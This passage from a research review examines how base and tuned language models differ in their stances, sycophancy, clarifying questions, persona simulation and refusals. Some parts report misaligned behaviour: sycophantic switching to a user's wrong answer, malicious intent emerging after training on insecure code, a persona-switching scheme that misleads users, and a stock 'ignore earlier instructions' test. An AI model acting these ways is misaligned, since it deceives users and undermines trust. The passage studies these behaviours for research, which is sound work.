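They also tested the effect of an implied speaker. Before each of 500 contentious questions, they named a group, such as Democrats, in one of three ways: as the answer to an earlier survey question, as a short self-description, or as an instruction to pretend to be a member. They kept the wording that worked best for each question. Most models then matched the group somewhat better, and davinci reached 0.840 for Democrats and 0.832 for Republicans. But a neutral instruction that named no group raised davinci's score for people aged 18 to 29 from 0.796 to 0.837, so part of the gain from naming a group may come from adding any text to the prompt.

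This supports the argument less than one might expect. If davinci's stance simply depended on the implied author, naming a party should have changed its answers a lot. Its answers to survey questions seem to have depended only weakly on the author, perhaps because multiple-choice questions don't much resemble anything that Democrats or Republicans write.

### Are base models more consistent than tuned ones?

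Moore, Deshpande and Yang (2024), in *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?*, present seemingly direct evidence against the argument. They used GPT-4 to write about 8,000 questions, including translations, on more than 300 topics, and tested how much a model's answers changed between versions of a question. One measure compares paraphrases, such as "Do you think abortion should be legally allowed?" and "Do you support the legality of abortion?" Another compares different questions on a topic, such as whether euthanasia is morally acceptable and whether the law should permit it.

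They convert each answer into support for or opposition to the topic, because "yes" may mean either, depending on the question. They then find the distribution closest on average to all of the model's answers and measure how far the answers are from it. The result is 0 if the answers never change. With two possible stances, it reaches about 0.46 if the model is certain each time but takes opposite sides equally often.

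Base models were more consistent than their tuned versions, except that the tuned Llama 3 was more consistent across paraphrases. The table gives the results for different questions on the same topic.

| | Average inconsistency | Most consistent topic | Least consistent topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B, base | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.20 |
| Llama 3 70B, tuned | 0.19 | 0 | 0.45 |
| People (84 participants) | 0.29 | 0 | 0.44 |

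Like the human participants, the tuned model was consistent on women's rights but changed sides on euthanasia. The base model's consistency varied much less from topic to topic.

Moore and colleagues controlled for order effects more carefully than most. They shuffled the options, checked that the models produced answer letters, and left out most smaller models, which had shown a bias towards certain positions. The base models they kept had at least 34 billion parameters, which may be why they didn't run into the problem that Liu and colleagues found in models with 7 or 8 billion.

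The prompt format is a bigger concern. The base models needed a worked example before they would answer, and the example was always "Is this a question?" with the answer "yes". That could have biased them toward answering "yes" to everything. A model that always answered "yes" would be perfectly consistent across paraphrases, because "yes" means the same thing in all of them. This bias can't explain consistency within a topic, where "yes" counts as support on some questions and opposition on others. On controversial American topics, "yes" meant support on about 65% of the questions.

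A lack of confidence could explain both results. The measure uses the model's probabilities, so a model that splits evenly on every question, like Model C, counts as perfectly consistent. Moore and colleagues say in a footnote that they want to distinguish this case from a model that swings between extremes. But using probabilities also makes real changes of side look small when a model is unsure. The maximum of 0.46 matches the square root of the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a standard measure of the difference between distributions. On that scale, a model that constantly changes sides, giving support a probability of 0.67 on half of the questions and 0.33 on the other half, scores about 0.12, which is the base Llama 3's average.

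Tuned models tend to put most of their probability on one answer, as Jang and colleagues found, so the measure penalises them more for the same change of side. It also penalises people, who had to answer a plain "yes" or "no". Moore and colleagues acknowledge this for their human participants, but it matters just as much for the comparison between base and tuned models. One could settle that comparison by counting how often each model's most likely answer changed sides, or by comparing the models only on questions where they were equally confident.

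The result still suggests that large base models don't give wildly different answers whenever the wording changes, at least when an example shows them the format. But the tests did not vary the implied author, so a model that gave a stable average over many kinds of author would have passed them.

### How tuning gives a model a stance

Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, followed the stances of models through post-training. They selected 550 prompts on 11 topics, 50 for each, such as "Should we close the gates and stop immigration?" At regular points during training, the model wrote five responses to each prompt, and GPT-4o estimated the probability that each response supported the topic, opposed it or was neutral. The model's value on a topic is the average of these estimates:

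$$v_s(T) = \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y}\left[\, p(s \mid x, y, T) \,\right]$$

Here $T$ is the topic, $x$ is a prompt on that topic, $y$ is a response, and $s$ is support, neutral or oppose. Two of the researchers checked 100 responses and agreed with GPT-4o on 92% of them.

They trained the same base models on two popular instruction-tuning datasets. WildChat consists of real conversations between people and a chatbot, and Alpaca of tasks and responses that a model wrote. For Llama-3-3B, the average stance on immigration changed over the whole of instruction tuning as follows:

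| Training data | Change in neutral | Change in support |
|---|---|---|
| WildChat | +0.38 | not stated |
| Alpaca | +0.01 | +0.15 |

With WildChat, the neutral share was close to its peak after 9% of the training steps. Both runs began with the same base model, so the difference must come from the tuning, most likely from the data. Bhatia and colleagues suggest that WildChat makes models neutral because its responses come from GPT-3.5, which often declined to take sides. If so, the model may have learned how an assistant responds to contentious questions rather than acquired a moderate view of immigration.

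The base model's starting point is less certain. GPT-4o had to label every response as support, neutral or oppose, even if it didn't answer the question. If the base model sometimes continued with more questions about immigration, GPT-4o may well have labeled them neutral. Bhatia and colleagues also studied only post-training and left the contribution of pretraining for later work.

They conclude that instruction tuning largely sets a model's values and that preference optimisation usually changes them little, because the preferred and rejected responses in common datasets take similar stances. But one of the three preference methods they tried raised support on climate change by 0.27, more than instruction tuning on Alpaca raised support for immigration.

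### Amplifying the opinions in the data

A model tuned on a mixture of opinions doesn't necessarily end up with the same mixture. Liu and colleagues tested this by writing 25 versions of each question in a set from OpinionQA and pairing each version with the majority answer of one of two groups. They varied the first group's share of the answers from 0% to 100% in steps of ten percentage points, and trained the three base models on each mixture. Every model began with instruction tuning, which taught it to answer with an option number, and some then went through preference optimisation, reinforcement learning or both.

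They measured the outcome by counting the questions on which the model gave each group's majority answer:

$$\text{agreement} = \frac{n_1}{n_1 + n_2}$$

If 70% of the training answers are Democratic, and the trained model sides with Democrats on 85 questions and Republicans on 15, its agreement is 0.85. It has amplified the imbalance in the data by 0.15. (These numbers are invented.)

All the models amplified the imbalance on questions that the training had covered. The amplification remained when Liu and colleagues used the models' full probabilities instead of counting only the top answer, which treats an answer with a 70% probability as if the model always gave it. The amplification was weaker when the models reasoned before answering.

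On questions the training hadn't covered, the models still moved towards the group with more answers in the data, but they didn't amplify the imbalance. Once a group's share passed about 70%, adding more of its answers made little difference. The models had therefore learned something more general than a list of answers, though they applied it less strongly to new questions.

A stance can also pass from one model to another through data that contains no opinions. Liu and colleagues asked trained models with opposite leanings 5,000 questions from each of three ordinary benchmarks, including one of school mathematics, and then trained smaller base models on the answers. In every combination they tried, the smaller models' leanings differed in the same direction as those of the models that supplied the answers. If something similar happens when base models pretrain on text written by assistants,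 part of their lean could come from other models' post-training.

The trained stances were often hard to change. In one test, Liu and colleagues told versions of Llama-3.1-8B to ignore earlier instructions and choose the other party's answer. Among models trained in two stages, those that were neutral after both stages switched on 58% of the questions where they had first given the closer party's answer. Models that leaned Democratic throughout switched on 14%, and models that leaned Republican throughout switched on 2%. Attributing the other party's answer to an outside source had even less effect on the models with a steady lean, which switched on at most 2% of the questions.

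## What the user wants

A person who types "Can you fix this paragraph?" has some purpose in mind, such as getting a landlord to repair a boiler, and the words reveal only part of it. People who say that base models have no awareness of what the user wants may mean any of three abilities:

- Modelling the writer means representing the beliefs and goals of whoever wrote the text, in a way that affects what the model writes next.
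- Serving the asker means producing one text rather than another because it would help the person who asked to reach their goal.
- Checking means finding out whether one has understood, for example by asking a question, before going on.

Someone can have one of these abilities without the others. A con artist models his victims closely but doesn't serve them.

### Inferring who wrote the text

Pretraining rewards a model for working out who wrote a text and why, as Andreas argues in *Language Models as Agent Models*. He starts from a simple account of where training text comes from. A writer has beliefs $B$ about the world and desires $D$ about how it should be. These lead to an intention $I$ to communicate something, and the intention leads to a text $U$:

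$$(B, D) \sim p_{\text{agent}}, \qquad I \sim p_{\text{intention}}(\cdot \mid B, D), \qquad U \sim p_{\text{utterance}}(\cdot \mid I)$$

The model's only input is $U$. But the start of a document is evidence about the writer's beliefs and goals, which affect the rest of it. Suppose a writer sets out to give the best evidence that rutabagas are sentient. Few writers believe this, so general knowledge about vegetables won't help the model much. To continue the text plausibly, the model has to predict what else such a writer would believe.

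Andreas first used an invented encyclopedia, where he knew the right answer, to test whether a model makes such inferences and uses them. Each article was a list of ten statements by one author. A-type authors drew their statements from one set, B-type authors from another, and O-type authors from both, even if the statements contradicted each other. Andreas trained a small model on 10,000 of these articles without labeling them by author type.

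After five tokens of an article, a simple classifier could read the author's type from the model's internal state with 98% accuracy. That is about as good as possible if each statement is one token and the two sets are equal in size and don't overlap. A perfect guesser would then misclassify only the O-types who happened to draw all five statements from the same set. The probability of this is 2 × (1/2)⁵, or 1/16, and a third of the authors are O-types, so the guesser would be right 1 − 1/48 of the time, or about 98%. When Andreas set the model's starting state to the average for A-type articles, it wrote as an A-type author 89% of the time.

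His best example from real text is a model that Alec Radford and colleagues trained on 82 million Amazon reviews in 2017. The training text didn't include star ratings, yet the activity of one unit in the network predicted with 92% accuracy whether a review was positive or negative. Fixing that unit at a high or low value made the model write favourable or unfavourable reviews.

Neither model had any post-training, so these results apply to base models. The stories that open Andreas's paper are weaker evidence, because they come from text-davinci-002, a tuned model. The information the two base models represented was also very simple. Knowing that a reviewer likes a pair of trousers is much simpler than knowing what someone hopes to get out of a request. Andreas says the experiments show only narrow slices of belief and intention.

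### How a stated opinion reaches the answer

In *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models*, Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026) looked for the parts of a larger model that let a user's opinion change its answer. They studied cases in which the model can answer a question correctly but switches to a wrong answer after the user endorses it. They gave the tuned Llama-3.1-8B multiple-choice science questions with and without a sentence such as "I believe the answer is (B)". At least one wrong opinion changed the model's answer on about a third of the questions it reliably got right.

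The researchers wanted to know which attention heads were responsible. An attention head is a component that moves information from one position in the text to another, and this model has 1,024 of them. They ran the model on both versions of a question, took one head's output at the last token from the run without the opinion, and inserted it into the run with the opinion. If this moved the model back towards the right answer, the head had helped to cause the switch. They measured the movement as

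$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\Delta_{\text{patched}} - \Delta_{\text{opinion}}}{\Delta_{\text{plain}} - \Delta_{\text{opinion}}}$$

where $\Delta$ is the model's score for the right answer minus its score for the answer the user endorsed. Suppose $\Delta$ is 3 without the opinion and −1 with it. If replacing one head's output raises it from −1 to −0.5, the recovery is 0.5/4, or 0.125, so that replacement undoes an eighth of the opinion's effect. (These numbers are invented.)

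Some heads in the first 17 layers carry the opinion, since they mattered when the prompt contained one but not when the researchers only swapped the letters on two of the options. Others, in the last 15 layers, mattered in both cases and retrieve whichever answer the model is about to give.

Chen and colleagues then repeated the test on the base model. The two versions shared seven of their ten strongest early heads and nine of their ten strongest late heads. Post-training had hardly changed the late heads, whose average recovery was about 0.12 in both versions. The tuned model's ten strongest early heads averaged 0.116, while the same heads averaged 0.051 in the base model. Tuning therefore seems to have strengthened existing parts instead of building new ones. The doubling is probably somewhat overstated, because picking the tuned model's highest-scoring heads favours any that scored high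 by chance. A line fitted through all the early heads suggests an increase of about a third.

The prompts for the base model, however, contained no user. "I believe" refers to a user only if the text is a conversation, so the researchers replaced the opinion with the bare statement "The answer is (B)." and ended the prompt with "The answer is (". A document that gives an answer once will usually give the same answer again, so B is a sensible prediction even if it is scientifically wrong. An earlier claim can affect a later answer in both the base model and the tuned one, but the experiment doesn't show that the base model keeps track of who made the claim.

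Stronger opinion heads don't make the tuned model better at giving users what they want, because someone who suggests a wrong answer to a physics question usually still wants the right one.

### Fixing a paragraph

The difference between modelling a writer and serving one is easiest to see in a single request:

> Can you fix this paragraph? The boiler has been broke since Tuesday and your engineer never came. I have rang you four times. If its not repaired by Friday I will be withholding the rent.

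A base model might treat this as the start of a forum post and add: "I don't want to sound rude but the flat is freezing and I have a small child. English is not my first language. Thanks in advance!" This continuation models the writer well, because it fits a tenant who is angry but worried about tone and gives a believable reason for asking strangers for help. But it leaves every mistake in place. The model might instead write the first response in the thread: "Don't bother with letters, mine ignored me for months." This shows response intent because it is a reply, but it doesn't help someone who needs a letter.

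When a tenant asks a model to "fix" a paragraph about a broken boiler, a helpful reply would change "broke" to "broken", "have rang" to "have rung" and "its" to "it's". It would keep the Friday deadline, because the tenant wants the boiler repaired soon. It might also warn that withholding rent can put a tenant at risk of eviction in some places. The tenant didn't ask for legal advice, but the warning serves their goal of living in a warm flat. If a student preparing for an English exam sent the same paragraph, the warning would be pointless, and a list of the mistakes would be more useful than a corrected copy.

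Just changing the goal and seeing whether the output changes doesn't test for this ability. A base model would also write something different if the prompt began with "English homework, unit 6", because the heading is evidence about the kind of document. A useful test needs cases where the most likely text differs from the most helpful text. For example, in a forum where the first response is usually a complaint, the pretraining loss favours a complaint over a helpful answer.

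A prompt can also make the helpful text the likely continuation, for instance by presenting the paragraph as part of a professional editor's correspondence with a client. Andreas describes a test of this on TruthfulQA, a set of questions chosen because the most common answer on the internet is wrong. With an ordinary question-and-answer prompt, a model gave truthful answers about 38% of the time. When the prompt attributed the answers to a Professor Smith who had thought carefully about them, and included truthful answers to unrelated questions, the figure rose to 58%. A prompt full of conspiracy theories reduced it to below 20%. The example answers may have helped as much as the description of the professor, and 42% of the answers were still wrong. But the prompts contained no facts about the test questions, so the information behind the extra correct answers must already have been in the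 model. The model can therefore serve the asker by predicting a persona who is trying to help, even if it doesn't do so by default.

Tuning doesn't consistently make models give more weight to what people say they want. In *Whose Norms?*, Borah, Augenstein and Mihalcea (2026) wrote scenarios in which someone's preference conflicts with a local custom, such as a dinner guest in India who would rather eat while the food is hot than wait for the host. After tuning, Llama chose the preference much more often and Qwen slightly more often, while DeepSeek and Mistral chose the custom more often. This evidence is indirect because the preference belongs to a character, not the user. It also assumes that the base models' answers depended on what the options said. The order of the options was random, so a base model that always chose the first one would appear to weigh preference and custom equally.

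### Asking before answering

People in conversation guess at each other's meaning, but they also build common ground, the knowledge and assumptions that both people know they share. They do this with remarks that researchers call grounding acts. A clarifying question ("Do you mean the boiler or the radiators?") prevents a misunderstanding. A follow-up question ("Has the landlord replied?") asks for more about something already understood. An acknowledgement ("I see") signals that the listener is ready to go on.

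*Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations* (Shaikh, Gligorić et al., 2023) compared how often people and models use grounding acts, such as clarifying questions. It used 300 conversations between people, in which one participant was giving emotional support, teaching English or asking for a donation to charity. Given the transcript up to each of that participant's turns, a model wrote its own version of the turn. GPT-4 then labelled the grounding acts in both versions. On average, GPT-3.5's turns were 77.5% less likely than the human ones to contain a given act. In the emotional-support conversations, it never asked a clarifying question.

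The same paper tested a base model, Llama 7B, and three tuned versions of it on the emotional-support conversations. In the table, the first number is the percentage of turns that contain the act. The number in brackets is Cohen's kappa multiplied by 100, which measures how closely the timing of the act matched the human conversation. Zero is the agreement expected by chance, and 100 is perfect agreement.

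| | Follow-up questions | Acknowledgements | Clarifying questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 27.9 (36) | 12.9 (30) | 3.1 (48) |
| Llama 7B, base | 15.6 (18) | 15.3 (23) | 3.0 (14) |
| With instruction tuning | 15.2 (19) | 16.7 (29) | 2.2 (14) |
| With instruction tuning and DPO | 11.2 (12) | 16.1 (18) | 2.1 (5) |
| With instruction tuning and PPO | 12.1 (13) | 14.1 (20) | 2.6 (7) |

PPO is a reinforcement learning method, used here to train models on human preferences. The human kappa values come from a small separate test in which pairs of support professionals each wrote the next turn.

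The base model asked clarifying questions about as often as people did, but usually in different places. Its prompt was a transcript of a supportive conversation, where such questions are likely, so the result shows that the model can ask them but doesn't show whether it would when given a bare request. The figures for clarifying questions are also uncertain, since 3% of roughly 1,100 turns is only about 33 questions.

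Both preference optimisation methods lowered agreement with people on all three acts, compared with instruction tuning alone, and lowered the frequency of the acts in five of the six comparisons. In a second experiment, Shaikh and colleagues tuned Mistral 7B and tested it at ten points during each stage. Agreement showed no trend during instruction tuning but fell steadily during DPO.

They found a likely cause in the preference data. In UltraFeedback, the dataset they used for DPO, 13.8% of the preferred responses contained a question, compared with 18.4% of the rejected ones. A rater who judges one response at a time sees the delay a question causes, but not the better answer it might have led to.

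Instructing GPT-3.5 to use grounding acts, such as follow-up and clarifying questions, carefully didn't solve the problem. The share of its turns with follow-up questions rose from 11% to 42%, well above the human rate. It also began to ask clarifying questions, but their placement matched people's no better than chance.

### Clarifying questions in real use

Roleplaying a counsellor is an unusual task, so a later study, *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues, 2025), used logs of people talking to commercial chatbots. The chatbots asked for or offered clarification in 2% of their turns, while users did so in 6% of theirs. In a comparison set where people played the assistant, they also clarified in only 2% of turns, so the low rate isn't a failing in itself.

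A stronger sign of trouble is that users corrected a misunderstanding in 18% of their turns with chatbots, against 3% with human assistants, although the two sets of conversations covered somewhat different tasks. Misunderstandings also tended to continue. In one set of logs, the chance that a user's turn dealt with a misunderstanding rose from 12% at the start to 30% if their previous turn had too. The chatbots gave more than the user had asked for in 45% of their turns. Covering several readings of a request at once can avoid a clarifying question, but it breaks Grice's maxim of quantity.

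The researchers used these logs to build a benchmark called RIFTS, with about 1,700 opening messages. They trained a model to forecast how a user would react to the assistant's reply, and used its most confident correct forecasts to decide whether the assistant should ask something or simply answer. Seven tuned models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3-mini, chose correctly 96% of the time when no question was needed and 2% of the time when one was. Some of the labels are debatable. "What causes tailbone pain?" counts as needing clarification, though many people would be happy with a list of causes. But another message reads, in full, "I need to remove a heart", and a 2% score means the models almost never asked about messages like this either.

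These models may fail to notice that a request is unclear, or notice and answer anyway. Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, tried to distinguish these two failures. They gave ten tuned models 1,000 questions, more than half of them ambiguous, such as "Who played Annie?", which has different answers for the films of 1982, 1999 and 2014. When asked whether a question was ambiguous, most models correctly identified 60% to 80% of the ambiguous ones. When asked for an answer, even the models that sought clarification most often did so on only about 5% of the ambiguous questions. Adding relevant Wikipedia passages to the prompt lowered that rate further.

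Su and Cardie conclude that models recognise ambiguity but don't show it. Many of the models also called a large share of the clear questions ambiguous, which weakens the evidence that they recognise ambiguity. The prompt that asked for answers also told the models to answer directly, so those that didn't ask for clarification were partly following instructions. For "Who played Annie?", naming all three actresses would be better than asking which film the person meant. The ten models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are well behind the best models of 2026, which may ask more often.

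### Training a model to be the user

A user has a goal and pursues it through the conversation, while an assistant has to work out what someone else wants. Developers often test assistants by having another tuned model play the user, but Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025), in *Flipping the Dialogue*, found that tuned models do this badly. In one test, the simulated user had asked a multiple-choice question, and the assistant replied that it didn't know and asked for the answer. In about 61% of cases, GPT-4o, playing the user, slipped back into the assistant's role and named an answer.

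Naous and colleagues therefore trained Llama models on about 344,000 real ChatGPT conversations to predict the human's messages, given a short summary of what that person was trying to do. A special token marked the point where the person left. They started some runs from a base model and others from its tuned version to see whether earlier training as an assistant helped. The table gives the results for the 8-billion-parameter models.

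| Measure | Started from tuned model | Started from base model | Real users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variety of wording in first messages | 89.0 | 94.6 | 94.0 |
| Overlap with the wording of the summary (lower is better) | 8.9 | 2.7 | 1.7 |
| Ending the conversation when the real user did | 57.0 | 63.5 | – |
| How human the text looked to an AI detector | 56.5 | 80.2 | 90.2 |
| Staying in the user's role | 95.5 | 94.0 | – |
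| Keeping to the original goal | 97.8 | 94.7 | – |

Starting from the base model gave better results on the first four measures, while starting from the tuned model was slightly better for staying in role and keeping to the goal. The base model did better on the first four even though, before this training, it predicted users' messages less well than the tuned model did, with a perplexity of 48 against 21 when both had the summary. (Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss, so 48 means the model was as uncertain as if it had to choose among 48 equally likely tokens.)

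Naous and colleagues conclude that base models are neutral and that developers can train them to play either the user or the assistant. Their results show that assistant training leaves habits that make a model less convincing when it plays a user. But not every base model is neutral, since the Qwen2.5 base models already reply to every bare question.

Assistants also did worse with the trained users. GPT-4o scored 74.6% on a set of mathematics and programming tasks when another copy of GPT-4o played the user, but 57.4% when the 8-billion-parameter user model did. Like real users, that model paraphrased its requests, added new demands and spread information unevenly over the conversation. But the researchers also discarded any of its messages longer than 25 words, to stop it from revealing the whole problem at once, and this limit may explain part of the drop.

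## How base models imitate conversations and assistants

Naous and colleagues had to train base models to play the user, but a base model can play the assistant without further training if the right text comes before the request. This supports a serious objection to the claim that base models lack conversational norms. Base models are trained on many conversations, so they have learned the norms as patterns, including what happens when someone breaks one. For example, an interviewer often repeats a question that a politician has dodged, and to predict this, a model has to represent the question as unanswered.

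The objection is right that a base model can imitate a conversation, but by default the model doesn't converse with the person typing, because that person is not normally one of the speakers in the text. A developer can make that person a speaker by writing the prompt as a transcript that includes their messages.

### A prompt of fourteen conversations

Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, turned base models of up to 52 billion parameters into rudimentary assistants by putting a long text before every request. It contained 14 invented conversations, about 4,600 words in all, between a person and an assistant who was always polite, helpful and accurate. Two of the researchers wrote it without much planning, before they had any tests to score it on. It works as follows:

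1. A program joins the 14 conversations, the user's message and the label that opens the assistant's turn into a single document.
2. The conversations show what kind of document this is. After 14 of them, the likeliest continuation by far is the rest of a fifteenth.
3. They also show what the assistant is like, so a rude or lazy reply becomes improbable.
4. The model writes the assistant's turn. In a transcript the person speaks next, so the model goes on to write the label "Human". The program treats that label as the signal to stop, and the real user types the next message.

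The last step uses the model's tendency to start a new user turn after its answer to end the reply. The same behaviour lowered the Qwen model's score in *Soft Tokens, Hard Truths*.

An invented example shows why several conversations work better than one. Suppose a fifth of the people who answer questions in transcripts are consistently helpful, and the rest manage a helpful conversation half the time. The odds that this assistant is a consistently helpful one start at 1 to 4. Each helpful conversation doubles them, so after 14 they are

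$$\frac{0.2}{0.8} \times \left(\frac{1}{0.5}\right)^{14} = 4096 \text{ to } 1.$$

After one conversation the odds are still only 1 to 2. A language model need not do this calculation, but Askell and colleagues observed an effect in the same direction. People who chatted with the models seemed to find them less helpful and honest when the prompt had only one sample conversation. The researchers left out models with no prompt because these would have been very unlikely to keep to the dialogue format or to stop.

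The prompt also affected behaviour that it didn't demonstrate. None of its 14 conversations shows the assistant refusing a dangerous request, yet the prompted models often avoided harmful behaviour, apparently by generalising from the assistant's character. Small models wrote worse code with the prompt than without it, while the two largest wrote better code.

Prompting has a different effect from training on the same text. After the list 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 63, a model expects 64. A model fine-tuned on that list doesn't expect a new document to begin with 64, although it will pick up the counting pattern if it sees some of the list. To get the effect of the prompt without having to include it every time, Askell and colleagues trained a copy of the model to match the prompted model's predictions:

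$$L(\theta) = D_{KL}\big(p_0(X \mid C) \,\|\, p_\theta(X)\big)$$

Here $C$ is the prompt, $X$ is other text, $p_0$ is the original model, $p_\theta$ is the copy, and $D_{KL}$ measures how far the copy's predictions are from the original's. Users preferred the prompted original to the copy about 53% of the time, so most of the prompt's effect had moved into the copy's weights.

Askell and colleagues also describe a limit of this method. An assistant in a transcript may imply that it can book a flight, because a human assistant could, even though the model cannot. The model has followed the norm of responding suitably to a request, but the claim is true only of the character.

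### The persona selection model

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, apply the same idea to finished chat products. They claim that a language model learns during pretraining to simulate many personas, including real people, fictional characters and fictional AI systems, and that post-training then refines the model's picture of one persona, which they call the Assistant and which users mostly interact with. Anthropic's *The persona selection model*, a summary for general readers, describes a base model's performance of the Assistant as pure roleplay. It says that post-training makes the character more knowledgeable and helpful without fundamentally changing its nature.

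Marks and colleagues do not claim to have originated the idea, which predates its name. They credit Andreas and Shanahan, among others, and the pseudonymous writer janus, whose 2022 essay *Simulators* distinguished a model from the characters it simulates. In *the void*, the blogger nostalgebraist (2025) applied similar reasoning to chatbots.

Marks and colleagues illustrate the first claim with a short story that the Claude Sonnet 4.5 base model completed. Linda wants her former colleague David to recommend her for a vice-president's job. She doesn't know that he has been pursuing the same job for months. He gives her a lukewarm reference, and her chances fade. They argue that writing this requires a model to represent what both characters want and what Linda doesn't know. But betrayal at work is a familiar plot, and a single completion can't show how detailed the model's picture of David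 is. Andreas's experiments are better evidence that base models represent an author's beliefs, though the beliefs involved are much simpler.

The second claim predicts that training a model to give some response should make it more like the sort of character who would give it. Marks and colleagues cite work by Betley and colleagues in which models trained to write insecure code for simple programming tasks began to express a desire to harm people. Writing insecure code has little to do with harming people, but someone who sneaks security holes into other people's programs may well be malicious. When users in the training data explicitly ask for insecure code, training on the same code no longer has this broad effect. This comparison is strong evidence because the code is the same and only what it implies about its author has changed.

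Descriptions can shape the character too. Berglund and colleagues trained a model on many versions of the sentence "The AI Assistant Pangolin responds in German." When prompted to respond as Pangolin, the model answered in German, although it had not been trained on any examples of Pangolin doing so.

Other evidence comes from inside the models. A sparse autoencoder breaks down a model's internal activity into features, each of which tends to respond to a recognisable concept. Autoencoders trained on a base model usually work well on its tuned version, which suggests the features keep their meaning after tuning. When researchers strengthen features that respond to sycophancy or sarcasm in human writing, the Assistant becomes sycophantic or sarcastic. Lu and colleagues found a direction in tuned models' activity that separates the Assistant from less assistant-like characters. The same direction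 exists in the base models, where it seems to represent helpful, professional people.

Chen and colleagues similarly found that a base model and its tuned version share most of the attention heads through which a stated opinion affects an answer. In one study that Marks and colleagues cite, just under 1% of features were specific to the tuned model, and such features often concern refusals or the chat template. Marks and colleagues also warn that inherited features may be easier to interpret than new ones, which would lead researchers to overestimate how much carries over from the base model.

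### Behaviour that no character explains

Tuned models sometimes behave in ways that don't seem to fit any character. When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 worked out that it does, answered "No", and then corrected itself. Other models have claimed that 9.11 is greater than 9.9. Marks and colleagues attribute such cases to the limits of the underlying model. Similarly, a novelist trying to write a believable character may have that character say that water boils at 50°C because the novelist doesn't know any better.

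That is plausible for arithmetic, but it makes the account hard to refute. If human-like behaviour counts as evidence for a persona and strange behaviour counts as a failed attempt at one, almost any behaviour fits the account. A useful test is one where the account's prediction could fail, as with the insecure code.

Marks and colleagues also looked at what tuned models write outside a conversation. When they gave Claude Opus 4.6 the request "Please write me a poem about cats" without any chat formatting, the model continued with what looked like the end of a programming notebook file. Even a recent tuned model can therefore treat a bare request as part of a document, and whether it tries to answer depends heavily on the chat template.

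A second experiment gave the opposite kind of result. A message in the user's turn says that a coin flip will decide between two tasks, one that Claude Sonnet 4.5 prefers and one that would help someone cause mass harm. The message breaks off just before the result. In one version, heads led to the preferred task, and the tuned model continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%. Across many versions, the base model gave each outcome a probability of around 50%. If the tuned model were only predicting the user's words, there would be no reason for it to favour heads. The Assistant's preferences therefore seem to have affected the text of the user's turn.

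Marks and colleagues leave open how much of a tuned model's behaviour the Assistant persona explains. At one extreme is the shoggoth view, named after a shapeless monster from horror fiction, in which the model has its own goals and only wears the Assistant as a mask. At the other extreme, the model is like an operating system that runs the Assistant and has no goals of its own. An intermediate possibility is that post-training creates a simple mechanism for switching between personas.

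Their example of the middle view has two personas: Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Developers train the model to be knowledgeable but to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. The model could learn to simulate an Alice who lies, or it could simulate Alice most of the time and switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. In the second case, no character lies but the user is misled, and studying Alice's honesty wouldn't reveal the problem.

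The evidence from shared features doesn't settle this, because a system with hidden goals would probably also reuse what it learned about people to play the Assistant convincingly. Marks and colleagues think that more post-training could make personas less important, since reinforcement learning can produce goal-directed play in chess without human examples. The account didn't seem to them to become less useful during 2025, when developers expanded post-training considerably, but they didn't measure this.

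### Refusals by base models

Some base models refuse harmful requests, though researchers used to assume that models learned to do this only in post-training. In *Base LLMs refuse too*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) gave 100 harmful requests to three base models, Qwen 1.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 9B and LLaMA 1 7B. The base models refused 48% of them on average, and their chat versions refused 90%. Both groups refused 3% of harmless requests, so the base models weren't just refusing at random.

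The researchers put each request in a conversation format that opened a turn for an assistant. The word "assistant" may have affected the results. As one commenter on the post pointed out, a base model would probably predict that a "henchman" has fewer scruples. The scoring was also rough, since it looked for openings such as "I cannot", which can express either an objection or an inability. The rates therefore show that base models can refuse, and sometimes do so by default in an assistant's role, but not how often they refuse in general.

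The persona account fits this result, because respectable people in books and on forums also refuse to help with crimes. Another possible explanation, though a less interesting one, is that Qwen 1.5 and Gemma 2 came out after ChatGPT, and their training text may have contained its refusals. LLaMA 1 is a better test because its web data ends before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. It refused about half of the harmful requests, mostly in short, blunt statements, while its chat version gave long moral explanations. In the discussion below the post, Kissane and colleagues add that Pythia 12B, another older base model, refused 13%. When the prompt began with a description of a helpful, polite AI assistant, it refused all of them, although in many cases it said that it didn't understand or couldn't help.

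Learning to refuse therefore doesn't require text from ChatGPT, but the more polished refusals of newer base models may well come from it.

### Chatbot text in pretraining

Newer base models are hard to interpret for the same reason in other tests. Their pretraining may include three things that earlier models' pretraining mostly lacked:

- Web pages now contain conversations with chatbots, which people post and discuss. A model can learn from these how an assistant replies, in the same way as it learns how a recipe is written.
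- Developers also add such material on purpose. Commenters on Kissane and colleagues' post pointed to Qwen2's technical report, which describes pretraining data with "high-quality multi-task instruction data" and text generated by earlier Qwen models.
- Filtering removes text. The developers of Gemma 2 filtered out "unwanted or unsafe utterances", which may make a refusal a likelier continuation of a harmful request because fewer examples of compliance remain.

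None of this changes the training objective. Both critics and defenders of Kissane and colleagues agreed that such models still learn by predicting the next token. But the training text has changed, and Liu and colleagues suspect this is why the Qwen2.5 base models answered every bare question.

Chatbot text in the training data also complicates the persona selection model. When a recent base model plays a good assistant, it may be combining what it learned about helpful people or imitating ChatGPT. Marks and colleagues acknowledge that information about earlier chatbots seems to influence the characters that current ones play. Separating the two explanations requires models trained without any chatbot output.

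### Models trained on old text

Several groups have trained such models for other reasons, usually to study history or to test forecasting without the answers appearing in the training data. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) trained TypewriterLM, a 7.24-billion-parameter model, on 54 billion tokens of English from 1700 to 1913. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) trained a 13-billion-parameter model on 260 billion tokens from before 1931.

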